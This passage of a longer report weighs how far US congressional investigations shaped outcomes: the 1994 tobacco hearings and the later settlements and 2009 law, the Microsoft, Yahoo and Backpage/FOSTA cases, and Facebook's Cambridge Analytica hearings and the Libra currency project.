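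So a congressional investigation gave leaked documents protection that a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer could not guarantee. The documents might have survived without it, because in May 1994 an anonymous sender using the name "Mr. Butts" also sent about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, an antismoking researcher at the University of California, San Francisco.

### An election ends one inquiry and a prosecutor ends the other

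Republicans won the House in November 1994, and Waxman lost his chairmanship. Thomas Bliley of Virginia, who had defended the industry at the April hearing, became chairman of the full Commerce Committee. He represented Richmond, where Philip Morris made cigarettes, and received more tobacco money than anyone else in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP Wins Spell Brighter Days for Tobacco Firms*. The investigation stopped, and Waxman, without subpoena power, resorted to reading from Philip Morris's research papers on the House floor in the summer of 1995. The Congressional Record (1995) printed the papers, which included progress reports on studies of smoking and anxiety and of the ratio of nicotine to tar.

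The perjury inquiry lasted longer. Marty Meehan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and other members of Congress first asked the Justice Department to examine the evidence in May 1994. In December he sent a long memorandum, *Meehan Memo* (Meehan, 1994), which he presented as the basis for a grand jury investigation of the companies, their executives and some of their lawyers and consultants. The department opened one. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry* reported that by 1996 the department had widened the case to cover false statements to agencies as well as to Congress, and had subpoenaed about a dozen tobacco employees to testify.

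The Justice Department never charged any of the seven executives. It dropped the criminal investigation in September 1999, the day it filed a civil suit against the industry, according to California Healthline's *DOJ Sues Tobacco for Fraud, Racketeering*.

The wording of the answers was an obvious obstacle to prosecution. Wyden had asked what each man believed, so a prosecutor had to show that the witness privately believed something else. Proof that nicotine is addictive would not have been enough. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, an analysis of Philip Morris's files, shows what a defense could have argued. The company argued in 1994 that scientists disagreed about what "addiction" meant, and an internal presentation from 1995 described nicotine as only one of several reasons people smoke. Some people at the company may well have believed this, or found it convenient to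 believe. A question about what the company's own experiments had found would have left less room for this defense.

All seven executives had left the industry by 1996, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report cited by Truth or Fiction. At least one departure has a simpler explanation than the hearing. Donald Johnston ran American Tobacco, which Brown & Williamson's parent company bought at the end of 1994.

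### The FDA's rule and the Supreme Court

Kessler went ahead without Congress. In August 1996 the FDA declared nicotine a drug and cigarettes a device for delivering it, and issued a rule that barred stores from selling tobacco to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising that young people were likely to see. DeNoble had given the agency an affidavit after he testified, and the FDA drew on the subcommittee's hearings to argue that the companies intended nicotine to act on the body. The FDA's use of this evidence is one of the better-documented effects of Waxman's investigation.

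The Supreme Court struck down the rule in March 2000, holding by 5 votes to 4 in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* that Congress had never given the agency the power to issue it. The reasoning resembled Kessler's own warning. Drugs and devices must be safe to stay on the market, and the FDA had found cigarettes extremely dangerous, so if the law covered cigarettes, the agency would have had to ban them. Yet Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would remain on sale. Writing for the majority, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that smoking was one of the country's most troubling public health problems, but after the ruling only Congress could give the FDA authority over tobacco.

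### The states get the money and the documents

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies on May 23, 1994, less than six weeks after the hearing, but the case did not originate there. The state's lawyers had been developing it since 1993. They sought to recover what the state had spent treating poor smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program. For forty years the companies had beaten individual smokers in court by arguing that smoking was their choice. That argument didn't apply to a state, which could also afford a long case. More than forty states eventually sued.

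In June 1997 the companies and state attorneys general agreed on a national deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. It would have limited the companies' exposure to lawsuits, so it needed an act of Congress. The 1994 testimony then became a problem for the industry. At the first Senate hearing on the deal, several senators were angry that executives still would not admit that nicotine was addictive, and Orrin Hatch, the committee chairman, said he would have to call them in to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*. A new set of chief executives testified to Bliley's committee in January 1998 and conceded that nicotine was addictive in the common sense of the word.

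In April 1998 a Senate committee voted 19 to 1 to approve Senator John McCain's bill to enact a tougher version of the deal. The bill would have raised the price of a pack by $1.10 and cost the companies $516 billion over 25 years, without giving them the legal protection they wanted. The companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertising that attacked the bill as a tax increase. On June 17 supporters got 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and the bill died.

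The states then settled without Congress. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already made separate deals worth about $40 billion. On November 23, 1998, the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies, which agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise. They closed their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, and paid for an antismoking foundation. They raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately.

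The litigation also made public the company files that Waxman had failed to get. Minnesota's lawyers forced the companies to produce millions of pages, and the national settlement required them to put documents from the state cases online. The archive at the University of California, San Francisco, which grew out of the anonymous delivery to Glantz, now holds more than 19 million documents. After a Minnesota court rejected the companies' claims of attorney-client privilege over about 39,000 documents, Bliley subpoenaed them and posted them on his committee's website in April 1998. Though he was friendly to the industry, he released far more of its papers than Waxman had.

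### The racketeering case and the 2009 law

The Justice Department's civil suit accused the companies of running a fraud for 45 years. *Statement by Assistant Attorney General David Ogden on the Filing* (1999) cites internal documents that traced the alleged fraud to a meeting of tobacco chief executives at New York's Plaza Hotel in January 1954. The government called DeNoble as a witness. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, who is not related to David Kessler, found that the companies had violated the racketeering law by deceiving the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and marketing to children.

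The companies paid nothing for it. The department had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but a federal appeals court blocked that claim in 2005, as the department acknowledged in *Statement of Justice Department Spokesman Eric Holland* (Holland, 2005). The law allowed only measures to prevent future violations, so the judge ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light" and to publish statements correcting their past claims. The corrections first appeared in newspapers and on television in late 2017.

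Congress passed a tobacco law in 2009, after Democrats had won both chambers and the presidency. The House had passed a bill in 2008, but President George W. Bush's administration opposed it. Waxman, by then chairman of the full Energy and Commerce Committee, brought it back the next year. The Senate passed it by 79 votes to 17, and President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on June 22. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, but its main competitors complained that the advertising limits would lock in the company's lead.

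The act lets the FDA regulate how companies make and market tobacco products. The agency may require companies to reduce nicotine but not to remove it completely, which avoids the ban that had troubled the Supreme Court. Congress also told the FDA to reissue its 1996 rule almost unchanged, and barred companies from using labels that suggest a safer cigarette, such as "light" and "low", without the agency's permission. Kessler had told Waxman's subcommittee in 1994 that smokers of low-yield cigarettes often got more tar and nicotine than they thought. The 2009 law can therefore be traced clearly to the investigation, though more to Kessler's testimony in March than to the chief executives' in April.

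### How much the hearing contributed

Explaining why the law took so long, Phil Schiliro, Waxman's chief of staff at the time, told Gordon (2021), in *Big Tobacco wars hint at how long Congress could take*, that public opinion "really started to shift" in the years after the hearing. This is a participant's memory, and the available numbers give it limited support. In 1981, more than eight in ten Americans already told Gallup that smoking caused lung cancer. World Politics Review's *Facebook and Big Tech Are Facing Their ‘Big Tobacco’ Moment* instead credits Jeffrey Wigand, a former Brown & Williamson research chief who appeared on *60 Minutes* in 1996, with settling the public debate about disease, but little of that debate remained by then.

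Smoking rates do not show an effect either. In the federal government's health survey, 25.0 percent of adults smoked in 1993, 25.5 percent in 1994 and 24.7 percent in 1995. In the University of Michigan's annual survey, the share of high school seniors who had smoked in the previous month rose from 31 percent in 1994 to 36.5 percent in 1997. It then fell to about 24 percent by 2003, after the settlement, price increases and new antismoking campaigns. A televised hearing was unlikely to make many people quit, and the rise among seniors through 1997 counts against the claim that it changed behavior.

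The hearing may have changed how far people trusted the companies. Old research showing that nicotine was addictive was more embarrassing for Brown & Williamson because its chief executive had just denied on television that it was. Wigand later said that watching the testimony had angered him, and he became an important source for the FDA and for Mississippi's lawyers. In August 1996 a Florida jury that had seen the Brown & Williamson papers awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a smoker with lung cancer. In 2001 he became the first individual to collect damages from a tobacco company.

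The other explanation, that whistleblowers and lawsuits brought about the change, fits the dates better. Before the executives testified, Williams had copied his documents, Mississippi had planned its case and the FDA had begun its inquiry. Smokers' lawyers had filed a large class action in New Orleans two weeks before the hearing. The states also had the means to continue once Congress stopped, as The Christian Science Monitor's *If Citizens Will Butt In* noted in 1995. Without the April hearing, the Master Settlement Agreement would probably have looked much the same.

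Waxman's wider investigation deserves more credit than the day the seven executives testified. It gave Kessler a platform, freed DeNoble to speak and protected the leaked papers. The executives' denials made all of this easier to understand and gave the industry's opponents an image they could use for decades.

### The "Big Tobacco moment"

Senators have applied that picture to technology companies for years. In October 2021, after the former employee Frances Haugen gave Congress Facebook's internal research, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said the company was "facing a Big Tobacco moment". Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, agreed with the analogy, The Japan Times (2021) reported. In May 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee invited the heads of Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok to a June hearing titled "Is This Social Media's Big Tobacco Moment?", according to Roll Call's *Social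 media CEOs called to Senate Judiciary hearing* (2026). The White House then reportedly helped Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google avoid appearing, in return for supporting the chairman's child-safety bills, according to a Politico account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai reportedly spared from tough Senate hearing*.

The comparison is strongest on hidden research. In both industries, employees studied possible harms, executives publicly played down the findings, and insiders disclosed them. Scientific American's *Google, X and Facebook Are Modern-Day Tobacco Companies* quotes Zuckerberg's testimony that existing research "has not shown a causal link" between social media and worse mental health among young people. His statement sounds like Campbell's claim that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer. Courts have again acted before Congress.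 In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for harm to a young user, and Senator Josh Hawley called that verdict and another "indictments of the United States Congress", according to Legis1.

But Campbell was denying a scientific consensus, while Zuckerberg was describing a real dispute. Axios' *Why Big Tech is harder to rein in than tobacco* (2021) called the evidence against technology companies "considerably murkier" and added that their products change fast enough to make new rules obsolete. Cigarettes changed little between 1994 and 2009. Public Knowledge, a group that favors regulation, concedes that even the technology industry's harshest critics see substantial benefits in its products, whereas most public health officials would be happy if cigarettes disappeared.

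The legal position differs too. Section 230 and the First Amendment protect much of what appears on a social media service, so plaintiffs have had to focus on design features such as endless scrolling. Tobacco companies had no protection as broad, though the federal law on warning labels blocked some claims. The states that sued them could also claim the cost of treating smokers, calculated from Medicaid records. It is much harder to calculate what a social media company has cost a state.

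## Microsoft, Yahoo and Backpage, 1998 to 2018

Four years after the tobacco hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Bill Gates, the chief executive of Microsoft. Eleven weeks later, the Justice Department and twenty states sued the company. Federal agencies had already been pursuing Microsoft for seven years, so the timing is weak evidence that the hearing led to the lawsuit. Congress had more influence in two later cases involving Yahoo and the classified-advertising site Backpage, though only the Backpage investigation ended in a law.

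### Bill Gates and a case already under way

The Federal Trade Commission began looking into Microsoft's hold on operating systems in 1991, according to CNNfn's *Microsoft, DOJ timeline* (1998). The commissioners deadlocked twice in 1993 over whether to file a complaint. The Justice Department then took over, and in 1994 Microsoft agreed to change its contracts with computer makers. In October 1997 the department accused Microsoft of breaking that agreement by making manufacturers who wanted Windows 95 take its web browser too. In December a judge ordered the company to stop while the case continued. Forth noted in *Gates testifies at hearing* that eleven state attorneys general and the European Commission were also investigating by the time Gates testified.

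The Seattle Times' *Gates* (1998) reported that the committee had been making its own inquiries for several months before the hearing on March 3, 1998. Its chairman, Orrin Hatch, represented Utah, where Microsoft's competitor Novell was based. Gates sat for four hours beside two of his harshest critics, Jim Barksdale of Netscape, which made a competing browser, and Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems. He denied having monopoly power, which he defined as the ability to keep out new firms and control prices alone. Barksdale asked the PC users in the audience to raise their hands, then asked how many of them did without Microsoft's operating system, and none did.

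Hatch won one useful concession from Gates, who agreed to release computer makers from confidentiality agreements so that they could talk to investigators, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1998). The site thought little else new had come out. From the opposite political side, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Crying Silicon Tears* called the hearing "a dream come true" for a Justice Department that wanted to widen its case. But the department had already asked a court the previous October to strike down parts of the confidentiality agreements. Gates's promise may have made some witnesses easier to question, but the government was going to question them anyway.

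The Justice Department filed its broader suit on May 18 (Justice Department 1998). The release of Windows 98 explains the timing better than the hearing does, since the government wanted to act before the new version, with its built-in browser, reached customers. In August, government lawyers questioned Gates on video for about twenty hours, using his own emails and with no five-minute limit on questioning. They played excerpts at the trial, where his evasive answers hurt Microsoft far more than anything he had told the senators.

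In 2000 the trial judge ordered Microsoft split in two. An appeals court reversed that order the next year but upheld the finding that the company had illegally protected its monopoly. Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department and accepted restrictions that lasted until May 2011. Route Fifty's *Software execs state case for Microsoft antitrust suit* (1998) reported that Senator Patrick Leahy, at another hearing in the summer of 1998, asked Microsoft's competitors to consider whether Congress needed to rewrite the antitrust laws. Congress did not rewrite them, and the government won its case under the existing laws.

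### Yahoo and the jailed dissidents

In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send abroad the government's instructions to his newspaper on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo's Chinese business gave the police information that helped identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Michael Callahan, Yahoo's general counsel, told a House hearing in February 2006 that the company had not known what the police were investigating. The Dui Hua Foundation, which works on behalf of Chinese prisoners, later showed that the police had told Yahoo China in April 2004 what they suspected Shi of.

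In October 2007 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2007) asked Callahan to return with Jerry Yang, Yahoo's chief executive and co-founder. The November 6 hearing was titled *Yahoo! Inc.'s Provision of False Information to Congress*. Callahan said that he had not known the wording of the police request when he first testified, and that he regretted not correcting himself once he learned it. Prosecutors never charged him.

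Tom Lantos, the committee's chairman, told the two men, "While technologically and financially you are giants, morally you are pygmies." At his urging, they bowed to Shi's mother, according to Democracy Now!'s *Yahoo Officials Defend Role in Chinese Journalist Jailing* (2007). When Yang acknowledged that Yahoo "could do better" by the family, Lantos answered, "You couldn't do less" (UPI, 2007). After the hearing, Yahoo executives met for the first time with relatives of Shi and of another jailed dissident, Wang Xiaoning.

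Wang and his wife had sued Yahoo in April 2007 with help from a human rights group, and Yahoo had asked the court to dismiss the case. Yahoo settled on November 13, a week after the hearing, which very probably explains the timing. As with the Wells Fargo board in 2016, members of Congress made a specific demand on television that the company could meet quickly.

Yahoo paid the families' legal costs and promised a fund for other imprisoned dissidents. It entrusted about $17 million to a foundation run by Harry Wu, a former political prisoner. In 2017 a group of dissidents sued, alleging that less than $1 million of this had gone to the people it was meant to help. A federal appeals court allowed their case to proceed in 2020.

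### A voluntary commitment that lasted

In October 2008 Yahoo, Google and Microsoft joined human rights groups, investors and academics in launching the Global Network Initiative. Member companies promise to interpret government demands for censorship or user data narrowly, to consider the risks to users before entering a country, and to let outside assessors check their work. The companies had announced their talks in January 2007, ten months before Yang testified, so his hearing did not start the initiative. The 2006 hearing, which also included Google, Microsoft and the network-equipment maker Cisco, and the bill that followed it are more likely influences.

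That bill was the Global Online Freedom Act, which Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, introduced the day after the 2006 hearing. It would have barred American companies from storing users' personal data in countries that censored the internet, and from giving it to those countries' officials except for legitimate law enforcement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in October 2007, two weeks before Yang testified, but the full House never voted on it. Lantos died the following February, and Smith reintroduced the bill in later Congresses without success. Companies argued that such a law could force them out of China, and their voluntary principles gave reluctant members of Congress an alternative to legislation.

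The initiative has outlasted most corporate promises made under political pressure. It was still assessing companies in November 2026, when *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) discussed the latest round. Yahoo changed at least one decision in line with its promises. Before expanding in Vietnam, it studied the risks to users and chose to run its Vietnamese-language services from Singapore, beyond easy reach of the Vietnamese police.

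But the initiative cannot fine members, though it can expel them, and its assessors depend on what companies are free to tell them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned in 2013 after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance, objecting that American secrecy orders kept companies from being candid with other members. The commitment also came too late for Shi, who left prison in 2013, about fifteen months before his sentence ended.

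### The Senate forces Backpage to hand over its files

Backpage became the leading American site for sex advertisements after Craigslist closed its "adult" section in September 2010, under pressure from seventeen state attorneys general. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Republican Rob Portman of Ohio and Democrat Claire McCaskill of Missouri, began investigating Backpage in 2015. Backpage called itself a "critical ally" against human trafficking because its staff screened the ads, and the senators wanted to see how the screening worked.

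Backpage refused to turn over documents subpoenaed by a Senate subcommittee, citing the First Amendment, and its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, skipped a hearing in November 2015. The following March, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court, its first civil contempt action in more than twenty years. A judge ordered Ferrer to comply in August 2016, and the Supreme Court refused to delay the order. Even with no senator opposed, getting a ruling took almost nine months from the missed hearing. An appeals court vacated the ruling in 2017 because the investigation was over, which weakened the ruling's value as a precedent.

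The documents contradicted the company's account of its screening. At the January 2017 hearing, Portman described a filter called "Strip Term From Ad", which Ferrer had ordered employees to create (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Backpage.com's Knowing Facilitation of Online Sex Trafficking*, 2017). If an ad contained a word such as "Lolita", "teenage" or "Amber Alert", the software deleted the word and the site published the rest. The company kept no copy of the original, so the police could not recover it. By late 2010 Backpage estimated that it was editing 70 to 80 percent of its adult ads, by hand or automatically. The subcommittee put this at well over half a million ads a year. A supervisor had told staff not to delete "young ads" unless the person was "clearly a child".

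The staff report came out on January 9, 2017, and within hours Backpage closed its adult section in the United States, complaining of censorship. The timing is good evidence that the report prompted the closure, because the company had resisted years of lawsuits and official pressure. The change was partly cosmetic, since many of the ads moved to the site's dating section. At the hearing the next day, Ferrer and his colleagues invoked the Fifth Amendment. Parents of two girls whom traffickers had advertised on the site then testified. The senators later referred the company to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

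### Why this investigation produced a law

Portman and McCaskill had evidence Backpage had tried to withhold from them and a specific legal problem to solve. Girls sold through Backpage had sued it in Massachusetts and lost because Section 230 shielded the site. The appeals court wrote in 2016 that the remedy lay in legislation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the girls' appeal on the day the subcommittee published its report. A California judge had also cited Section 230 when he dismissed state pimping charges against Ferrer and Backpage's two founders.

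Microsoft's critics did not need a new law, because the antitrust laws already covered what they accused the company of. The Yahoo case exposed a gap in the law, but closing it would have restricted several of the country's largest technology companies in a market they badly wanted. Backpage had few defenders in Congress, and the senators who had investigated it wrote the bill themselves. Portman introduced it in August 2017, with McCaskill among the sponsors. The main internet trade group opposed it at first, fearing lawsuits against its own members, but endorsed a revised version in November.

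The House passed the final bill, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), by 388 votes to 25 in February 2018, and the Senate passed it by 97 to 2 in March. Ron Wyden, who had asked the tobacco executives about addiction in 1994 and co-written Section 230 two years later, was one of the two senators who voted against it. President Trump signed it on April 11.

By then federal agents had already seized Backpage, on April 6, and a grand jury had indicted its founders and several executives in March, under older laws against promoting prostitution and laundering money. Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal charges, so prosecutors did not need FOSTA to close Backpage. A jury convicted Michael Lacey, one of the founders, of money laundering in 2023, and he received five years in prison. Ferrer pleaded guilty and testified against his former colleagues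 for twelve days. He avoided prison in 2025, according to HWG (2025), the law firm that represented him. The firm credits his cooperation with helping to establish a $215 million fund for victims.

### How prosecutors and victims have used FOSTA

The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly contributes to sex trafficking. The law also removed Section 230's protection against certain state prosecutions and against victims' lawsuits over trafficking.

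For several years hardly anyone used these powers. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted at least eleven federal criminal cases from 2014 through 2020 against people who controlled such sites. By March 2021 prosecutors had used the law's more serious charge in only one, against the owner of CityXGuide. In another case, a judge had dismissed the less serious charge. One person had sued for damages under the new criminal provision and lost, and no victim had received restitution under it. Officials told GAO that the law was new and that racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked. The U.S. Secret Service (2022) reported that the CityXGuide owner pleaded guilty, received 97 months in prison and had to forfeit more than $15 million.

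The New Republic called the law "a miserable failure" and pointed out that the only prosecution under it was not of Backpage, which Senator John McCain had promised to bring to justice. Faulting the law because Backpage was not prosecuted under it is slightly unfair, since the Constitution forbids applying a criminal law to conduct that preceded it. Still, the small number of cases is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the debate in Congress.

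Courts have since narrowed the law. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California ruled against victims who had sued Reddit over child sexual abuse images. It held that a website loses its protection from such suits only if its own conduct violates the federal trafficking law. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld FOSTA but held that its ban on facilitating prostitution covers only aiding the crime. Arguing for legalization or educating people about prostitution therefore remains lawful. The EFF, the digital rights group that left the Yahoo initiative, welcomed this as better protection for sex workers but warned that the ruling left websites uncertain about their liability.

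Craigslist shut its personal ads two days after the Senate vote, naming the bill as its reason and saying it could not risk its other services. This is the law's clearest effect on a company. Most other effects are harder to attribute, and the auditors concluded that nobody could separate the consequences of the law from those of the Backpage seizure five days earlier. Together, the two events split the market among many smaller sites, and several operators moved abroad. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to find trafficking victims and perpetrators had significantly decreased. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, while foreign sites might take months or years, if they replied at all.

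Sex workers had warned that losing these sites would make their work more dangerous, since many used them to find and screen clients indoors. For *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online. About 72 percent reported greater economic instability after the law and the seizure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers and the survey had no earlier measurements for comparison, so these figures cannot show how common the harm was. In 2019 members of Congress, including Wyden, introduced a bill for a federal study of the law's effects on sex workers' health and safety, but it did not pass.

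## Facebook, privacy and the House antitrust investigation, 2018 to 2022

President Trump signed FOSTA on the second day of the best-known technology hearings of the decade. On April 10 and 11, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified before almost a hundred members of Congress, who wanted to know how a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' personal data. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. The House antitrust investigation that began fourteen months after the hearings was far more thorough, but it led to only two minor laws.

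### Two days of questions about Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, made a personality quiz that about 300,000 Facebook users installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends as well, which gave Kogan access to data on tens of millions of people. He shared the data with Cambridge Analytica, a firm that later worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. According to *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), Facebook learned of this from *The Guardian* in 2015 and demanded that everyone involved delete the data. In March 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica might have kept it. Facebook said up to 87 million people were affected.

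Two Senate committees questioned Zuckerberg together on the first day. Their 44 members had five minutes each, according to the transcript in iMore's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg testifies before Senate*. The next day, 54 members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee attended, and each had four minutes. He came voluntarily, as one member told viewers.

The transcript of the second day of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Facebook* (2018), shows how little a member can do in four minutes. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, cut off several answers because she was short of time. Other members asked about Facebook's treatment of two conservative bloggers and a rejected ad for a state senate candidate, and one thanked the company for streaming the congressional baseball game. No member had internal documents to confront Zuckerberg with.

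Zuckerberg apologized and called the failure his own mistake. He confirmed that his own data was among the data sold and that Facebook tracked some people who were not signed in, and he said some regulation of the internet was "inevitable". But he would not commit to changing every default setting to minimize data collection, saying the question deserved "more than a one-word answer". When Eshoo asked whether he would change his business model to protect privacy, he said he was not sure what that meant.

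Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, predicted the outcome in his opening statement. "We have the hearings and nothing happens," he complained.

### What became of the promises

Facebook kept the promises that were easiest to check. Zuckerberg had said that political advertisers would have to verify their identity, that their ads would carry labels, and that the public could search an archive of them. Facebook introduced all three measures in the United States in May 2018. Zuckerberg had also promised that more than 20,000 people would be working on security and content review by the end of 2018, and the company soon reported 30,000.

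The hearings deserve little credit for either change. Facebook's general counsel had given senators the 20,000 figure in October 2017, at a hearing on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Zuckerberg announced the stricter advertising rules four days before he testified. The Russia hearing and a bill that would have required similar rules are more likely causes.

The promise to investigate apps had a more mixed result. Zuckerberg said that Facebook would examine every app that once had access to large amounts of data, ban the offenders and "tell everyone affected". According to court papers in Massachusetts, Facebook had suspended about 69,000 apps by September 2019, most of them because their developers had not cooperated, and had flagged about 10,000 for possible misuse of data. But when the state's attorney general asked which apps and developers these were, Facebook claimed legal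 privilege. The state's highest court held in 2021 that Massachusetts was entitled to the underlying facts.

Facebook's written answers were more informative than the testimony. In the 747 pages it sent the House committee in June 2018, Facebook disclosed that 61 companies had received extra time to use friends' data after other apps lost access in 2015. Zuckerberg had told members about the cutoff but not about these exceptions.

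### Privacy bills and the Honest Ads Act

Two Democratic senators introduced a privacy bill on the first day of the testimony. It would have required companies to get users' consent before using their data, and it never got a markup. Members of both parties said they wanted a national law, but for years they could not agree on whether it should override stricter state laws or let individuals sue.

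Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved 53 to 2 in July 2022. The bill would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed, overridden most state privacy laws and given individuals a restricted right to sue. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken protections in her home state of California, and the House never voted on it. The leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees tried again with a new bill in 2024, but the House committee canceled the markup just before it was due to start.

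California had passed its own privacy law in June 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had been collecting signatures since 2017 to put a privacy measure on the state ballot, and legislators passed a version of it in return for his withdrawing the measure. Facebook had helped fund the campaign against the measure but stopped the week Zuckerberg testified. It would have been hard for the company to keep funding opposition to a privacy law that week, so the hearings may have contributed a little to California's law and, through it, to the many state laws that followed.

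The Honest Ads Act, which senators introduced in October 2017, would apply to online political ads some of the disclosure rules that already cover television and radio. Zuckerberg endorsed it in his testimony. The House passed its provisions in 2019 and 2021 as part of larger election bills, which the Senate did not pass, and the act is still not law. In December 2022 the Federal Election Commission adopted a much narrower rule on stating who paid for an online ad. Facebook gave up little by endorsing the act, since it was already adopting most of the requirements and a law would have bound its competitors too.

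### The $5 billion order

The largest penalty came in July 2019, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook had agreed to pay $5 billion. The agency had confirmed its investigation on March 26, 2018, two weeks before Zuckerberg testified. It already had a legal basis for the case because Facebook had promised in a 2012 settlement not to mislead users about their privacy. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking that promise by letting apps collect data from the friends of people who installed them, even when those friends' settings appeared to prevent it.

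The new order also required a privacy committee on Facebook's board, outside assessments for twenty years and regular certifications of compliance from Zuckerberg. The FTC's two Democratic commissioners voted against the order because it did not hold Zuckerberg personally responsible or restrict how the company made money from data. The hearings may have made a token fine harder to defend, but the FTC would almost certainly have brought the case without them.

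The order has lasted longer than most of what Zuckerberg promised Congress, but the FTC and Meta are still fighting over it. In 2023 the FTC proposed tightening it, in part by banning Meta from profiting from minors' data. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta argued that only the court in Washington, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

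### The British committee and the empty chair

The British House of Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee obtained Facebook's internal papers, which the three committees of Congress had lacked in April. Its chairman, Damian Collins, repeatedly invited Zuckerberg during 2018. Zuckerberg declined, and a British committee has no practical way to compel a foreign executive who stays abroad.

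In November Collins learned that Ted Kramer, an American app developer, was in London on business. Kramer's company, Six4Three, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained internal emails, which the court there had sealed. Collins sent the Commons' serjeant at arms to Kramer's hotel with an order to hand over the papers. Kramer complied after officials brought him to Parliament and warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned. That month, members of parliament from nine countries questioned a Facebook vice president, who sat beside an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name on it.

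Collins published about 250 pages on December 5. They showed that Facebook had let some companies keep access to friends' data after cutting off others, and that managers had discussed tying access to advertising spending. In January 2013 Facebook had also blocked Vine, Twitter's video app, from finding users' friends, after an employee proposed it and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Facebook said that its opponent in the lawsuit had chosen the emails to mislead.

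The FTC later used the Vine episode in its antitrust case against Facebook, although the agency could demand such emails itself and may not have needed Collins to get them. The judge ruled in 2021 that conduct from 2013 was too old to justify the injunction the FTC wanted. In 2023 Britain passed an online safety law that Collins's committee had helped to promote. The committee's order for documents, which had depended on Kramer's travel plans, was more useful for getting evidence than Zuckerberg's attendance.

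### Libra, a project that Facebook gave up

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that it planned to run with 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, and expected to launch in 2020. Libra never launched, and it is the most likely example of a project that Congress stopped.

Members of Congress objected at once. Maxine Waters, the chairwoman of the House Financial Services Committee, asked Facebook to halt the Libra project, and David Marcus, the executive in charge, testified to committees of both chambers in July. He promised Facebook would not offer the currency until it had dealt with regulators' concerns. But central bankers had objected too. Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had already said Libra raised serious concerns about privacy, money laundering and financial stability. In September, France and Germany said they would block it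 in Europe.

Libra's partners began to leave in October, starting with PayPal. On October 8, senators Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown wrote to the heads of the payments companies Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that taking part could bring closer scrutiny of all their payments business. All three withdrew three days later. The companies cited regulatory uncertainty and may have been leaving anyway, but the senators had threatened each with a consequence it could measure. The withdrawals are the clearest effect that any member of Congress had on Libra.

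Zuckerberg testified to Waters's committee on October 23, after the largest payments companies had left the project. He gave US regulators a veto by saying that Facebook would not launch Libra anywhere without their approval, and that it would quit the project if the other partners went ahead without it. The partners redesigned the currency, renamed it Diem and moved it from Switzerland to the United States, but they could not get federal approval. In January 2022 they sold what was left to a California bank for about $200 million. Diem's chief executive said that talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

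Regulators stopped Libra, and Congress helped by frightening its partners and getting Zuckerberg to promise publicly to wait. Congress may also have had Libra in mind when it passed a law on such currencies in 2025. That law bars publicly traded companies outside finance from issuing them unless three senior officials unanimously agree.

### Sixteen months of documents

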